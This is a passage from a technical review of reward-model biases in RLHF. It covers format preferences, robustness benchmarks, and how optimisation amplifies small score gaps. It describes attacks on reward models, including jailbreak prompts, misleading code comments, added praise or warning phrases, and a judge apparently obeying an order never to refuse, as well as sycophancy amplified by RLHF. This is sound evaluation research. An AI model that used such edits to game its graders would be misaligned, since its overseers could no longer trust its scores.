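In the invented triangle example, the correct bulleted answer scored 2.6, the wrong bulleted one 2.3 and the correct plain one 2.0. Being correct therefore adds 0.3 ($c$) and bullets add 0.6 ($f$). The correct answer wins the easy and normal comparisons but loses the hard one, where only the wrong answer has bullets. If a reward model has a hard accuracy of 50%, the style bonus is larger than the difference in content in half of the pairs.

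Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. These three show the range among the 20 with the best averages:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The model with the best average scored 46.6% on the hard split, below the 50% that guessing would give. This is the paper's best-known figure, but seven of the top 20 models scored above 50%. SOLAR, a chat model that the researchers used as a reward model, did better on the hard split than on the easy one, so it seems to favour plainer answers.

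The Skywork model's hard accuracy is much lower on maths (28.4%) and code (30.7%) than it is overall. It picked the wrong solution about 70% of the time when that solution had the more elaborate presentation, whereas a model that couldn't judge the solutions would be wrong about half the time.

A separate correctness score doesn't necessarily distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, which ought to keep length out of the correctness score. But its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in maths and code, and separated clearly only on the safety questions.

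The hard split doesn't isolate the effect of markup. In two of its three cells, the wrong answer is also much longer than the right one. In the third, both answers are detailed and only the wrong one has Markdown, but GPT-4o seems to have removed wording as well as markup from the plain versions. For the safety questions, the right answers averaged 385 tokens in Markdown and 172 in plain text, a difference too large for asterisks and hyphens to explain. For the code questions, the two versions were nearly the same length (664 and 628 tokens).

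It is also uncertain how well RM-Bench predicts the quality of a policy. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of policies on other tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They used only four reward models, and the 0.55 correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

### Hard-split scores in 2026

The *SteerRM* experiments supply more recent results. Before trying out a remedy, the researchers ran RM-Bench on seven unmodified reward models:

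| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 87.6 | 68.2 | 39.1 |
| RewardBench 2 model, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 87.8 | 73.4 | 47.5 |
| RewardBench 2 model, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5 | 73.3 | 51.0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 |

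Skywork and URM scored within a point of their 2024 results, so the benchmark gives stable measurements. All seven models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, so it doesn't show that reward models have stayed the same since 2024.

Accuracy on the normal split is similar for most of these models, while accuracy on the hard split varies by 20 points. Tulu 3 picks the wrong answer in two-thirds of the hard comparisons, although it is about as accurate as the others when both answers have the same style. The two RewardBench 2 models come from the same developers but have different starting models. The one that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been trained as a chatbot, depends more on style, perhaps because that training left it with a preference for chatbot formatting.

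Many newer studies report only the average over the three splits, which can't reveal a format preference. Tulu 3 and SOLAR have similar averages, 66.5 and 64.8, although they err in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues report averages of 76.1 for their best generative reward model and 72.5 for GPT-4o, but no hard accuracy for either.

A very high average does imply a minimum accuracy on the hard split. The two-pass model of Jiao and colleagues, described earlier, averaged 85.9 on RM-Bench. Even with perfect accuracy on the easy and normal splits, it would need about 58% on the hard split, more than any of the seven models in the table. So better results on the hard split are possible, at least for a model that writes out its reasoning.

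### Markup as a clue to the right answer

Markup can also predict a benchmark's labels, and *UNMASK* measured how strongly it does so in RewardBench 2. In the questions about staying on topic, 82% of answers longer than 300 words were rejected. Their odds of rejection were 6.4 times those of shorter answers, which implies that about 42% of the shorter answers were rejected. The odds of rejection were 6.1 times as high for answers with more than three bullet points as for those with fewer, and 3.5 times as high for answers with at least three bold passages.

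On the factual questions, section headings showed the opposite pattern. About 47% of answers with headings were correct, compared with roughly 24% of those without.

*UNMASK* treats the on-topic result as independent support for the format bias that Zhang and colleagues describe, but the direction is reversed. Their judges mostly favoured bold text and lists, whereas here the answers with those features tend to be wrong. A reward model that favoured bullet points would lose accuracy on these questions, while one that favoured headings would gain accuracy on the factual ones. An average over all the questions mixes these effects with real skill.

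The search covered only the benchmark's data, so it doesn't show that any reward model uses these clues. *UNMASK* did check whether models use such clues, but on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One pattern in that task multiplied the odds of a label by ten, but neither of the two language models tested relied on it.

### When is a format gap an error?

Researchers who want to remove format preferences often assume that the score gap between formatted and plain versions should be zero. Zhang and colleagues say an unbiased reward model should prefer the marked-up version about 50% of the time, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also treats 50% as the ideal. Zang and colleagues instruct a judge to treat a block of text and a well-formatted list as equal if their content is equally good. In the training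 data for *RIGHTDIFF*, formatting is labelled immaterial unless the prompt asks for it.

Chen, Chen and Liu (2025) take the opposite view in *MDEval*, arguing that good Markdown structure is part of an answer's quality because it makes the answer easier to read in a web chatbot. They built a dataset of 20,000 items in English and Chinese to measure this structure, and their measure agreed with human judgements 84.1% of the time. This suggests that people judge structure consistently enough for a program to predict their judgements. The agreement rate doesn't measure how much structure people would give up for better content.

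A 50% win rate is the wrong standard if people really do prefer a format. If 60% of readers prefer recipes with a numbered list, a reward model that had learned this perfectly would score the list version slightly higher for every recipe, so lists would win 100% of the time. A model could also reach a 50% win rate by giving lists a large bonus on half the prompts and a large penalty on the other half.

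It makes more sense to compare the gap with what people choose. If a share $p$ of people prefer the marked-up version of a matched pair, the part of the gap that their preference doesn't explain is

$$\Delta(x) - \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the triangle example, the format gap of 0.6 predicts that 65% of people prefer the bulleted answer. The gap is correct if 65% do, and entirely an error if people are evenly divided. Checking this requires scores on the Bradley–Terry scale and several human votes on each matched pair. Zhang and colleagues had automatic judges compare their matched pairs, but the human votes they analysed were on answers that also differed in content. We therefore know that many reward models favour bold text, but not how much they exaggerate people's preference for it.

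Some evidence suggests that human preferences depend on the case. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which voters preferred the shorter answer to one at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much markup. The researchers selected the pairs for this outcome, so the pairs don't show how common it is. But if a reward model gave every answer a bonus for length and markup, the bonus would favor the rejected answer in all 1,000. Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs came from ordinary chat prompts, and it is hard to believe that bold text improved 98% of the answers, as ArmoRM's choices would imply.

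Prompts that explicitly ask for a format give a clearer test. If a user asks for plain text, the plain version of an answer should score higher than the same answer with markup, and if the user asks for a table, the table version should score higher. Scoring the same two versions under both prompts would show whether the reward model responds to the request or to the markup alone.

Matching human preference may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues argue that a format preference can cause trouble even if people share it, because a policy can add bold text more easily than it can improve its content. Neat formatting, like confident wording, may also sway voters who can't check the answer. A reward model that copies those voters' preferences has no unexplained gap by the formula above, but best-of-n could still use it to pick a wrong answer. For questions with a checkable answer, RM-Bench's hard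 split sets a better standard, where the correct plain answer has to score higher than the wrong one with headings and bullet points.

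## Do rankings survive changes that keep the meaning?

Other things besides markup can vary while the content of an answer stays the same. Users make typos, speech recognition gets a word wrong, and two chatbots phrase the same advice differently. If a reward model's scores reflect quality, changes like these shouldn't reverse its ranking of two answers.

### Why the tests look at rankings

Suppose someone puts ten quotation marks before an answer and ten after it. The content is the same but the answer looks worse, so a somewhat lower score is fair. Nobody can say exactly how much lower, which makes the score itself hard to test. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, got around this by editing both responses in a preference pair and checking whether their order changed. If $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the edited prompt and response, a robust reward model should satisfy

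$$r(x, y_c) > r(x, y_r) \iff r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_c) > r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_r)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Say the edit changes the chosen response's score by $a_c$ and the rejected one's by $a_r$. A correct ranking then survives if

$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) > a_r - a_c$$

Suppose a chosen response scores 2.0 and a rejected one scores 1.5. If the quotation marks lower both scores by 0.8, the ranking stays the same. If they lower the first by 0.8 and the second by only 0.1, the rejected response wins by 1.4 to 1.2. The test therefore detects edits that change the two scores by different amounts, and it detects them more easily when the original scores were close.

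A reward model's rankings can survive an edit even if its scores change a lot. Wu and colleagues found that some edits caused large shifts in raw scores but hardly affected accuracy. These shifts are harmless when best-of-n compares edited answers with each other, but they can change which answers pass a filter with a fixed cut-off.

### Twenty-eight edits

The pairs come from RewardBench. In the example that Wu and colleagues use throughout, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected one names three kinds of animal. The edits fall into three groups:

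- Nine use fixed templates. Some add quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web address or a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true", repeated five times. Two paste the chosen response into the prompt along with an instruction to ignore it. Two encode the prompt in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, with an explanation of the cipher.
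- Ten imitate noise that reward models might meet in use. Llama 3 70B paraphrases the texts, software translates them into Spanish and back five times, or a speech program reads them aloud and another transcribes them. Other edits misspell words, delete a word or replace letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets.
- Nine apply to one subject only. Four of them change Python programs, one changes the format of maths answers, and four wrap harmful requests in jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules.

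Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models with a scoring layer (3 to 27 billion parameters) and three generative ones (8 and 70 billion). All ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. The table gives the ranking accuracy, in percent, of three of these models before and after some of the edits. The starting figures vary because each edit applies to only part of the benchmark.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | internlm2-20b-reward | Skywork-Critic-70B (generative) |
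| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| One word deleted | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 92 → 90 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Chosen response pasted above the question | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Prompt in a 13-letter shift cipher | 91 → 66 | 92 → 68 | 95 → 86 |
| Look-alike letters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
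| Maths answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Code: "bad" comments on both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| Code: "bad" on the right program, "good" on the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| One of the four jailbreak prompts | 91 → 90 | 87 → 32 | 92 → 89 |

Adding quotation marks changed no model's accuracy by more than four points. Extra spaces, usernames, web addresses and a deleted word lowered accuracy by at most four points. So if both responses get the same superficial edit, the ranking usually doesn't change.

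Paraphrasing lowered the Skywork model's accuracy by 16 points, far more than typos did. Replacing letters with look-alikes was worse still and brought all three models close to guessing. Readers can't see the difference, but a tokenizer turns the altered words into different and much rarer tokens, so the model receives something close to gibberish.

The largest drops came from Python comments. Imagine a function that should double a number. The chosen program is correct and the rejected one isn't, but the edit labels them the wrong way round:

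```
return 2 * n  # bad
```

```
return 2 + n  # good
```

The comments don't affect what either program does, but eight of the ten models fell below 50%, and the smallest fell from 96% to 10%. A similar edit added the wrong program's code to the end of the right one, and vice versa. The added code never runs, because each original program ends by returning a result. The Skywork model fell from 93% to 15%.

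The models also differ a lot in what they can withstand. The jailbreak prompt that took internlm2 from 87% to 32% barely affected the Skywork models in the table, but it took the Self-taught evaluator, a generative model with 70 billion parameters, from 91% to 8%. The prompt is a long text that orders a chatbot never to refuse, and the evaluator, which is a language model, may have followed that order instead of judging the answers, though this is a guess.

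These differences change the models' rankings. Of the 28 edits, 18 changed which scoring-layer model was most accurate. A developer who chose a reward model by its RewardBench score would often have picked a different one if the test data had contained a little noise.

### Boxed answers in the maths questions

While making their edits, Wu and colleagues noticed a flaw in RewardBench. In every maths pair, the chosen solution puts its final answer in a box, using standard mathematical markup, and the rejected solution puts its answer under the heading "# Answer". A program could therefore rank every maths pair correctly just by looking for the box.

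One question gives a triangle inscribed in a circle, with one side as the diameter and one angle of 14°, and asks for another angle. The right answer is 76° and the rejected solution says 90°. The edit exchanges the formats:

| | Right solution ends with | Wrong solution ends with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pair | a box containing 76° | "# Answer" and 90 |
| Edited pair | "# Answer" and 76° | a box containing 90 |

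The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from just over 95% to 73%, so the box affects its scores, but it relies mostly on something else. A reward model that relied on the box alone would have fallen from 100% to 0%.

As in the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, the right solution wins the edited pair only if its lead in content exceeds the bonus for format, here the box. If that bonus is about the same for every pair, the 22-point drop means that content affected the score less than the box did in roughly 22% of the pairs. The model's accuracy on maths with the format held equal must lie between 73% and 95%, and the original benchmark score is the upper end of that range.

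The raw scores support this reading. After the swap, scores fell for the right solutions and rose for the wrong ones. The models must have learned to favour the box from their own training data, because a pattern in a test set can't help a model that hasn't already learned the same preference.

The preference isn't universal. The accuracy of internlm2 hardly changed (94% to 95%), and URM's fell from 98% to 91%. QRM-Llama3.1-8B went from 55% to 53%, but it was already close to guessing, so its small drop doesn't show robustness.

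QRM's results are a reason to interpret the accuracy drops with caution. It ranked only 71% of the unedited pairs correctly, although it was near the top of RewardBench, and several edits raised its accuracy. On the Python pairs, its accuracy rose from 70% to 91% when both programs got "bad" comments. Such comments can't make a model a better judge of code, so something about the unedited inputs, perhaps the template, must have lowered its accuracy.

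A drop in accuracy also understates how many rankings changed. Suppose a model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly, and an edit turns 20 right rankings into wrong ones and 4 wrong ones into right ones. Accuracy falls by 16 points, but 24 rankings change.

### Measuring lost confidence

Counting reversals misses smaller effects. If an edit lowers the predicted chance of the chosen response winning from 95% to 55%, the ranking is still correct. Zang and colleagues built their framework, Reward Auditor, to measure such losses. For each pair $i$ they compute the Bradley–Terry probability of the human choice before the edit, $M_i = \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$, and the same probability after it, $M_i'$. The loss of confidence is $d_i = M_i - M_i'$, and the effect size divides the average loss by its standard deviation:

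$$e = \frac{\bar{d}}{\text{std}(d)}$$

An average loss of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an effect size of 0.5.

A permutation test checks whether a loss could be due to chance. If the edit had no systematic effect, each $d_i$ would be as likely to be negative as positive. So a program flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average loss, relative to its spread, is at least as large as in the real data. If this happens in $c$ of $B$ rounds, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. A reward model counts as unsuitable for a given kind of input if the p-value is below a threshold such as 0.05 and the effect size exceeds a margin that the user sets. There is no standard margin, so users can reach different conclusions about the same model.

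Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on ten edits, five that change only the prompt and five that change only the responses. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant drop in confidence (at the 0.05 level) on the chat questions of two benchmarks. The counts come from the paper's published results. About one model per row would show such a drop by chance.

| Edit | Changes | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
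| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation marks | prompt | 2 | 3 |
| Spaces around punctuation | prompt | 3 | 1 |
| Random username | prompt | 12 | 11 |
| Random web address | prompt | 13 | 8 |
| Typos | prompt | 11 | 9 |
| Synonyms | responses | 20 | 19 |
| Longer version | responses | 4 | 20 |
| Markdown version | responses | 9 | 21 |
| Translation | responses | 22 | 22 |
| Translation, longer and in Markdown | responses | 11 | 19 |

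Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are less robust to changes in the responses than to changes in the prompt, and that synonyms and translation are their main weaknesses. The synonym result agrees with the drops that Wu and colleagues found after paraphrasing.

The results for length and Markdown depend heavily on the benchmark. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became less confident on RewardBench when both responses got Markdown (an effect size of 0.43), but more confident on RM-Bench (−0.49). One likely reason is that the two answers to an RM-Bench chat question already have the same style, while two RewardBench answers often come from different chatbots. Rewriting both as long Markdown texts removes any difference in style, so a reward model that had relied on that difference would lose confidence. But the rewriting may also remove real differences in quality, in which case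 the model should be less confident.

On the RM-Bench chat questions, four of the 26 models showed no significant loss under any edit: Starling-RM-34B, the DPO-trained Tulu 2 13B, and two Skywork models built on Gemma 2. Most models held up on maths and code, but many did not on the safety questions. Zang and colleagues conclude that a model has to be checked for each subject. FsfairX, for instance, did well on code and badly on safety.

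A model can pass the audit without being accurate, because a model that guesses is no less accurate after a typo. Starling-RM-34B did worse than guessing on some of RewardBench's harder chat questions. The audit would also barely detect some large changes in score. If a model's scores for two responses differ by 20 points, halving that gap would still leave its confidence above 99.9%.

The test is also one-sided, because Zang and colleagues look for weaknesses and don't count a rise in confidence as a problem. On harmful requests, where the right response is a refusal, ArmoRM's confidence rose by 1.89 standard deviations when both responses got Markdown, which is more than any model lost on those requests. ArmoRM still passes, even though this is one of the strongest format effects in the study.

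Zang and colleagues also trained policies with five low-risk and five high-risk reward models. For each reward model, they used PPO to train one policy on clean prompts and another with the edits mixed in. GPT-5 then compared the two policies, ignoring style. The riskier the reward model, the more often the policy trained with the edits lost (a rank correlation of −0.88). The change in ranking accuracy predicted this much less well (−0.26, which could be chance). The comparison favours their measure, because they chose the ten models for having very high or very low values on it. A fairer test would pick models at random.

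### Searching for an edit that reverses the ranking

Wu and colleagues did not tailor their edits to any particular reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for edits that defeat one model at a time.

Its definition of instability uses an ideal function $h$, the score that people would really give. An edit counts as meaning-preserving for a pair if the responses keep their substance and people still prefer the same one:

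$$h(x, y_c) > h(x, y_r) \quad \text{and} \quad h(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_c) > h(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_r)$$

The reward model is unstable on that pair if at least one such edit exists for which

$$r(x, y_c) > r(x, y_r) \quad \text{but} \quad r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_c) < r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_r)$$

A single successful edit is enough, however many others fail.

The first search uses paraphrases. The researchers compute how strongly each token affects the reward model's output and pick the five most influential positions in each response. They then instruct GPT-4o to rewrite the text at those positions while keeping the meaning. They repeat this for up to 15 rounds and stop as soon as the ranking reverses.

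In the second search, they add a warning to the end of the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and praise to the end of the worse one, such as "This response is helpful and safe". They try up to five pairs of phrases and stop at the first that works.

An attacker can also tamper with the training data so that a chosen word in the prompt reverses the ranking.

The test data were 2,312 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness set and pairs of true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The researchers edited only the pairs that a model had ranked correctly. The last two columns give the share of those pairs that they managed to reverse:

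| Reward model | Test data | Ranked correctly at first | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V2 (Llama, 8B) | Anthropic | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 4B) | Anthropic | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver (7B) | Anthropic | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama, 8B) | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 4B) | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
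| Beaver (7B) | TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

The third column matters as much as the last two. On TruthfulQA, the Skywork models initially preferred the false answer more than 70% of the time, much worse than guessing. Beaver ranked only about 155 of those pairs correctly, so its 99.4% covers a small, unusual subset in which the two scores may well have been close. The Anthropic figures are more informative. There, the paraphrase search reversed 586 of the larger Skywork model's rankings, about a quarter of all pairs in the set.

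### What changes inside the model

The researchers then asked whether the reversed pairs look different inside the reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 16,384 features and took hidden states from layer 12 as input. For each pair, they averaged each feature over each response and took the absolute difference between the two averages. They call a feature unstable if an edit shifts this difference, on average, by more than a threshold.

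Most entries in the raw hidden states shift a little, while many of the autoencoder's features hardly shift and a small group shifts a lot. A small classifier could use these shifts to tell reversed pairs from unedited ones. For paraphrases of the Anthropic pairs, it was 92% to 95% accurate with the autoencoder's features and 51% to 56% accurate with the raw hidden states, which is close to guessing. The gap was smaller in other tests, where the raw states gave 69% to 79% accuracy with added phrases and 68% to 82% with paraphrased TruthfulQA answers.

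The autoencoder computes its features from the same hidden states, so the information must be in those states too. Averaging the raw states over all the tokens of a response probably loses it. A simpler classifier and a different way of compressing the raw states didn't recover it.

It is less certain that the classifier detects instability. It distinguished unedited text from text that GPT-4o had rewritten, so it could have succeeded by recognising GPT-4o's style. When Claude did the rewriting instead, accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, still well above the 54% from the raw states. This suggests that the classifier relied partly on GPT-4o's style and partly on something more general. Adding paraphrased pairs whose ranking had survived would separate the two better. Using these features to correct scores worked better for added phrases than for paraphrases.

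### Do the edits really keep the meaning?

All three studies assume that people would rank the edited responses as they ranked the originals, but some of the published examples don't fit this.

One example from Zang and colleagues asks which day the 23rd falls on if the first of the month is a Monday. The original solution correctly says Tuesday, but the "longer version" says Wednesday. In another example, the original calls a Danish pork dish "roast beef", and the version with synonyms no longer contains the mistake. If an edit introduces an error like the first into the better response, a good reward model should reverse its ranking. The published examples don't show how many of the edits changed a response's accuracy.

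Wu and colleagues required three of their noisier edits to stay similar to the original by an automatic measure, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the meaning is kept. When software reads "Dolphin and shark" aloud and transcribes it, the result is "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer names two species. Deleting a word gives "Dolphin shark". People would also find it harder to choose between two garbled answers, so they would lose some accuracy too. None of the three studies reports how well people judge the edited responses, which is needed to measure that loss.

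Translation raises a similar problem. Zang and colleagues translate the responses but leave the question in English. A user who can't read either answer has no reason to prefer one, so a confidence near 50% would accurately describe that user's preference.

Some edits change the two responses differently, so the argument for testing rankings doesn't cover them. The "bad" and "good" comments are the clearest example. When both programs got the same comment, most models lost few points or none, although the Skywork model built on Gemma lost 20. The phrases added in the search for reversals are similar. Someone who couldn't check an answer might reasonably choose the other one after reading a warning that the first may be misleading, even if the warning is false. The failure on the Python programs is harder to excuse, because a judge only has to read the code.

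The paraphrases found by search also change the tone. In one published example, a user writes about feeling better when drunk, and the better response begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down". The search changes this opening to "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The advice that follows is the same, but some people would find the second version flippant, and on a sensitive subject that could change which response they prefer.

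### Possible or common?

Even if every edit kept the meaning, the search results would not show how often rankings reverse in ordinary use. The paraphrase search had up to 15 attempts per pair. If each attempt had an independent 3.5% chance of success, 15 attempts would reverse $1 - 0.965^{15}$, or 41%, of the pairs, the same as the figure for the larger Skywork model. The real rounds build on one another and target the weakest points, so this isn't an estimate for a single paraphrase. But it shows that a search can reverse many rankings even if reversals are rare without one. The researchers say they added phrases to show that instability exists.

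The edits that Wu and colleagues chose in advance are better evidence of how common reversals are. A single paraphrase by Llama 3 lowered the accuracy of the three models in the first table by 8 to 16 points. This is a net loss, so at least that share of rankings changed.

Some reversals matter more than others. If the score difference goes from 0.1 to −0.1, the predicted chance that people prefer the first response falls only from 52% to 48%. If it goes from 3 to −3, the predicted chance falls from 95% to 5%. A count of reversals treats the two cases alike. Reporting the size of the original score difference with each reversal would show how many of them changed high-confidence rankings.

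Ranking reversals found by searching matter more if something in practice also searches for high scores. Best-of-n sampling and RLHF both do. They don't use the reward model's gradients to choose words, and they are limited to answers that a language model is likely to write, but they make far more than 15 attempts.

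## What happens when a language model is optimised against the score?

When developers train a language model to earn high scores, a small format gap can cause a large change in how often the model uses that format. The reason is the formula for the best policy in RLHF, which can be shortened to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, and so stronger optimisation. For any two answers to the same prompt, the formula gives these odds:

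$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two equally good answers, one with bold text and one without, and the bold one scores 1 point higher. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy writes the bold answer 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ it writes the bold answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often as the plain one.

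The table shows how often the best policy uses the favoured format at several score gaps. The last column is for a starting model that uses that format in 1% of its answers.

| Score gap | $\beta = 1$, starting share 50% | $\beta = 0.1$, starting share 50% | $\beta = 0.1$, starting share 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 95% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 99.8% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 99.995% | 99.6% |

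The column for $\beta = 1$ also gives the share of people who would prefer the favoured format under the Bradley–Terry model, so at that setting the policy uses each format as often as people would prefer it. As $\beta$ falls, the policy uses the favoured format more often than that, until a format that 65% of people prefer appears in nearly every answer.

In the invented triangle example, a wrong answer with bullets outscored a correct plain one by 0.3. If the starting model wrote only those two answers, equally often, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would write the wrong one 95% of the time. If the starting model also wrote the correct answer with bullets just as often, the best policy would write that answer 95% of the time and the wrong one about 5%. So a format gap harms correctness most on hard questions, where the starting model rarely gets the answer right in any format, and mostly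 changes how the answers look on easy ones.

### The scale of the scores

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the scale of the scores matters as well as their order. Some training methods remove the scale. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Jiao and colleagues used it to train their two-pass judge. This normalisation protects against a badly chosen scale, but it could magnify small format gaps. Suppose four responses are equally good, but three plain ones score 2.00 and a bulleted one scores 2.06. After normalisation, the bulleted response gets 1.7 and the others get −0.6. The results would be the same if the bulleted response had scored 2.60. When the responses to a prompt hardly differ in quality,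 other differences that affect their scores, such as format, determine the update.

### Best-of-n uses only the order

In best-of-n sampling, the size of the gap between two equally good answers' scores doesn't affect which one is chosen. If the model writes both equally often, the higher-scoring one is chosen unless all $n$ samples are copies of the other, which gives it a probability of $1 - 0.5^n$. That is 75% for two samples, 94% for four and 99.998% for sixteen, whether the scores differ by 1 or by 0.01. If the higher-scoring answer is the one with a list and the model writes it only 10% of the time, it is still chosen from sixteen samples 81% of the time.

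Real answers also differ in content, so the effect of a list depends on how large the gap is relative to the other differences in score. Suppose that half of the answers have lists, that content scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a list adds 0.6. The highest-scoring of sixteen samples would then have a list about 75% of the time, compared with 99.998% when the content is equal.

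Best-of-n also has a built-in limit on how far it can move the policy. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that the selected answer outscores a fresh answer from the same model with probability $n/(n+1)$, and that its KL divergence from the starting model is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For sixteen samples, these are 94% and 1.8. Neither depends on the reward model, whereas RLHF with a small $\beta$ can move the policy much further.

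### When a trait becomes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out in general when optimisation makes a trait more common. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average scores of answers with and without it. Under weak optimisation, the share changes by roughly

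$$p\,(1 - p)\,\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

If a model always or never uses lists for some kind of prompt, its use of lists there changes little at first, because there is hardly any variation to select from.

Under strong optimisation, the average score no longer determines whether a trait becomes more or less common. The trait becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for answers with the trait than for answers without it. Suppose all plain answers to a prompt score 1.5, while 90% of the bulleted ones score 1 and the rest score 4. Bulleted answers average only 1.3, and with $\beta = 10$ they become slightly rarer. With $\beta = 1$ they become more common, because the few that score 4 outweigh the rest. A reward model can therefore push a policy towards a format even when the average score gap for that format is zero or negative.

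Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The averages came from a different language model's responses, so the score gap predicted the direction of the change even across models. The derivation applies to any trait, so a score gap between formats should predict changes in format the same way.

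### How few biased pairs it takes

Zhang and colleagues, who compared answers with and without bold text, lists and emojis, also ran a controlled experiment on where format preferences come from and where they lead. They started with UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, kept pairs with a clear difference in quality, and deleted the samples that contained the markup under study. Then they added a small number of matched pairs, in which the chosen response had bold text or a list and the rejected one was the same response without it. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on each mixture and measured how often it preferred the marked-up version of a new answer. They added bold pairs and list pairs in separate runs:

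| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins (bold pairs added) | List version wins (list pairs added) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The quality filter left 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is about 500 pairs at most. That was enough to turn a weak preference for bold text into one that held in 88% of cases.

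The design helps to explain why so few pairs had such a large effect. The two responses in an added pair differ only in markup, so the reward model can fit the label only by giving markup a higher score. The ordinary pairs can't correct this bias, because Zhang and colleagues had deleted the ones with markup. In a normal dataset, some plain answers beat marked-up ones, which should limit the bias. The same 500 pairs would probably have a smaller effect there. The win rates don't show whether these reward models would choose a worse answer for its formatting.

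### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then used four reward models to choose or train policies. One had no added pairs, one had 1.4% bold pairs, one had 1.4% list pairs, and one had both 0.7% bold and 1.4% list pairs. The policy experiments used a larger share of biased data than the "less than 1%" in the paper's summary, which applies to the reward model experiments.

For best-of-$n$, an 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 wrote the candidate answers. With the reward model trained with both kinds of added pairs, the share of winning answers that contained bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as $n$ increased, and the share that contained lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without added pairs.

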